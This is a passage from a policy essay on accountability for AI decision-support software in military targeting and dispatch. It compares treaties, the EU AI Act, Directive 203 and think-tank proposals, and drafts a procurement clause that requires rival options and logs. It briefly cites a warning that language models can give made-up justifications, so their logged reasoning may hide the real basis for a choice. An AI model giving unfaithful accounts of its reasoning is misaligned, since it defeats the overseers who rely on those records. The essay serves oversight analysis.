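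The UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons, has spent about a decade trying to agree on a definition. Its 2025 draft covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening. Lavender, as the officers described it, would fall outside that definition because a person approved each strike. This is a defensible limit for a treaty on weapons, but even full agreement on the draft would leave no common rule for target lists that people approve.

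Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which will be binding law, addresses the problem more directly. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or sets priorities for sending ambulances. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and can stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the software makes recommendations to a person who then decides.

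An ambulance dispatcher could use these powers to reject the crew that the software recommends. But Article 14 does not require the software to show her a closer crew that it left out because nobody had updated the crew's status. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which could help an investigator later, but it does not specify that the logs must include rejected options.

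Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and ambulance dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

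### A rule about the analysis itself

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for American intelligence analysis. Congress demanded better safeguards in 2004, after the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The directive requires analysts to "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They must also describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and distinguish evidence from their own assumptions.

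These duties apply before any decision-maker sees the matter, so they protect alternatives in a way that a right to reject the final answer cannot. The directive binds the intelligence agencies, which evaluate samples of their own products against it, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The directive's duties apply to the finished product, so an analyst who uses a chatbot has the same obligations as one who does not. In the case of the Chinese ship, a report that met the standards would have mentioned a plausible ordinary use for the cargo, if there was one, and told readers that a chatbot had made the identification. The directive was not written with chatbots in mind, but the duty to disclose their use follows fairly naturally from its requirement that analysts describe their methods.

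It is less certain which kinds of work and which organizations the rule covers. Agencies distinguish analysis from raw reporting, which passes on what a source provided, and a chatbot's reading of a cargo manifest could be presented as either. A special operations command is not an intelligence agency, although military intelligence staffs generally work to similar standards. Anyone investigating the ship incident would need to find out whether the analyst broke the rule or worked in a place where nobody applied it.

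In a letter quoted by Gulf News, the three senators who asked for investigations go further and call for standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can eliminate these errors, just as none can eliminate errors in human analysis. A duty to disclose which findings came from AI would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could compare the report with the analyst's chat history.

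Even with better enforcement, Directive 203 would cover only explanations of what is happening, and a commander also has to choose what to do. An analyst could properly assess whether the northern bridge is safe without mentioning boats as another way to cross. The nearest American equivalent for courses of action is the Army's requirement that plans be distinguishable, which a staff can meet by adding two plans it does not seriously consider.

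| Instrument | Does it cover software that only recommends? | Legal force | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Binding within the Pentagon | The approval |
| Political Declaration | Yes | None | The approval, through training |
| UN draft of 2025 | No | None yet | Human control of the weapon |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if high-risk and not purely military | Law, applying from December 2027 | The approval |
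| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Yes, through the product the analyst writes | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Alternative explanations and source descriptions |

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's current policy is to remove obstacles to AI. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the department an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. One of its projects, Agent Network, turns intelligence into options for commanders.

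There is a serious argument for speed, because an enemy who plans in minutes can act before a staff that plans in days has finished its first draft. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for urgent attention from policymakers, accepts that there is a serious case for using AI in data processing, targeting and decision support.

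Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, testified to Congress in May that wider use of Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Centcom's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). His office promotes such tools, and he did not report whether the choice of targets had become more or less accurate.

Software can save enough time for a staff to check every target and still finish sooner than before. Suppose a staff once took 200 hours to prepare 100 targets and software reduces this to 20. If an analyst then spends half an hour comparing each record with a recent picture, the total is still only 70 hours. But if the commander asks for 1,000 targets, the faster process takes 200 hours again and leaves no time for these comparisons. Before the Minab strike, the time that Maven saved seems to have gone towards a larger and faster attack. A rule that reserved part of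 the saved time for checks would let the military keep most of its advantage.

Stanley also praised Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that everyone from the operator to the president can use. This should prevent the confusion of staffs looking at different data. But any wrong record on the display then reaches everyone who uses it.

### The case for stricter duties

On 16 September 2026, critics of AI targeting testified at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass laws. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped. The Pentagon's usual answer, which it also gave to Bloomberg, is that a person is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. But a person can be in the loop,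 as one was at Minab, without being in control of the decision.

Some members of Congress find the present arrangements adequate. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a person is in the loop during strikes. Another lawmaker quoted in the article complained that Congress had set no clear framework for AI in lethal operations.

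A proposal described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would require some governance of decision-support software used to plan strikes. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a committee's approval does not make them law. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the steps in Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

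The best evidence that voluntary rules are not enough comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six principles for responsible AI in a memo. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one AI project. According to KJZZ, most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

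Ten officials cannot represent more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures, however, do not depend on a sample. The office that helps teach people about the principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and a stricter rule would achieve little if the same three people had to apply it.

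### What CSET and IAPS propose

Two policy groups have made detailed proposals. One of them, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its advice in April 2025. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where staff may use a decision-support system. It also recommends qualifying the operators, certifying units regularly, recording incidents and giving each unit a responsible-AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers.

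These measures mostly concern whether people use a tool competently. The incident records would be more useful if units also recorded options the software missed. An officer who finds a usable ford that the software never listed should be able to report it in the same way as a software crash. Otherwise the records will cover only visible malfunctions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the research institute IAPS, would extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. They would require one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, careful human review of each target at every stage, and legal reviews of the software. These measures safeguard the approval of targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want suppliers to preserve readable records of the model's reasoning, which might show an option that the model considered and dropped. But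 CSET warns that language models can produce made-up justifications, so a plausible reason for rejecting an option may not be the real one.

An imagined case in the IAPS memo shows how a well-run process can still fail to offer a full choice. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets with sources and estimates of civilian harm, choose one and ask for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the software finds a weapon that can arrive sooner but has a larger blast, and the officers weigh the danger to civilians against the chance of losing the target. Every option the software produces is a strike, so the officers have to come up with the idea of following the target until it reaches open ground themselves.

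### A sample procurement clause

A buyer could write a duty to keep alternatives into the contract for the software:

1. *Log.* The system shall record every option that it generated or screened out, with the score or rule that removed it.
2. *Rival.* Beside each recommendation, and in equal detail, the system shall show the strongest option that does not depend on the recommendation's main assumption. If it finds none, it shall display that fact and name the assumption.
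3. *Sources.* The system shall date the original source of each piece of evidence and give the same label to all evidence from that source.
4. *Urgency.* The buyer may switch off the second display in emergencies that it has defined in advance. The log shall continue.

In the flood case, the recommender could suggest only lorry routes, and all of them relied on the six o'clock survey. The second requirement would therefore have put this line beside the score of 87: "No option found that does not depend on the 06:00 road survey." This might have prompted the manager to telephone the bridge engineer. The manager would have had to open the log to see the southern road, which relied on the same survey. Boats would not have appeared even there, because a log can record only the options the software evaluated. Still, a list of only lorry routes might lead someone to ask about other transport.

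A supplier could meet each requirement on paper and still defeat its purpose. If the software deletes every weak bridge from its map before it builds any routes, it rules out hundreds of routes without generating them, and the log is empty unless the contract counts the deleted bridges as screened-out options. The supplier might also record everything in a 6,000-line file that nobody opens. A summary by reason, such as "212 routes removed: bridge limit", would be short enough to read, and an officer who knew that engineers had strengthened a bridge last month could challenge the removals.

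The rival plan is the easiest part to fake, because the supplier's software selects the main assumption. It could select the departure time and present the same road an hour later as the rival. To guard against this, the buyer could collect past cases, have experienced planners agree on the serious rival in each, and keep the cases secret from the supplier. The system would pass if it displayed that rival, or one at least as good, in 90 per cent of the cases.

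The number of test cases matters. A system that really shows the serious rival only 80 per cent of the time would pass a test of 20 cases about one time in five, but a test of 100 cases less than one time in a hundred.

Under the third requirement, a supplier could give a database and its copy different labels, which would make one record look like two. A tester can check for this by changing one original entry in a practice version of the system and noting what else changes. If changing the survey's time from six o'clock to nine alters the dashboard, the score and the recommended route, all three should carry the same label. If intelligence agencies object that naming sources would expose them, they could use codes such as "source 14", because readers need to know only that two claims share an origin.

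The second display takes up space and attention, and experiments with other kinds of warnings suggest that some officers will ignore it. The idea is not far beyond what suppliers can build, because the functions that Palantir added to Maven after the strike already do part of this work by looking for reasons to disqualify a target. Palantir's position that the government is responsible for the underlying data raises a harder problem. A supplier can label a source only if whoever entered the data recorded where it came from, so the buyer would have to accept a duty to make its own staff record this.

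The contract would also not bind the duty officer who reads the screen and writes the one-page summary. She could leave out the rival for lack of space, as she did the southern road. Her employer would need a staff rule, closer to Directive 203 than to Directive 3000.09, requiring her to pass on the strongest rival and mark which claims share a source.
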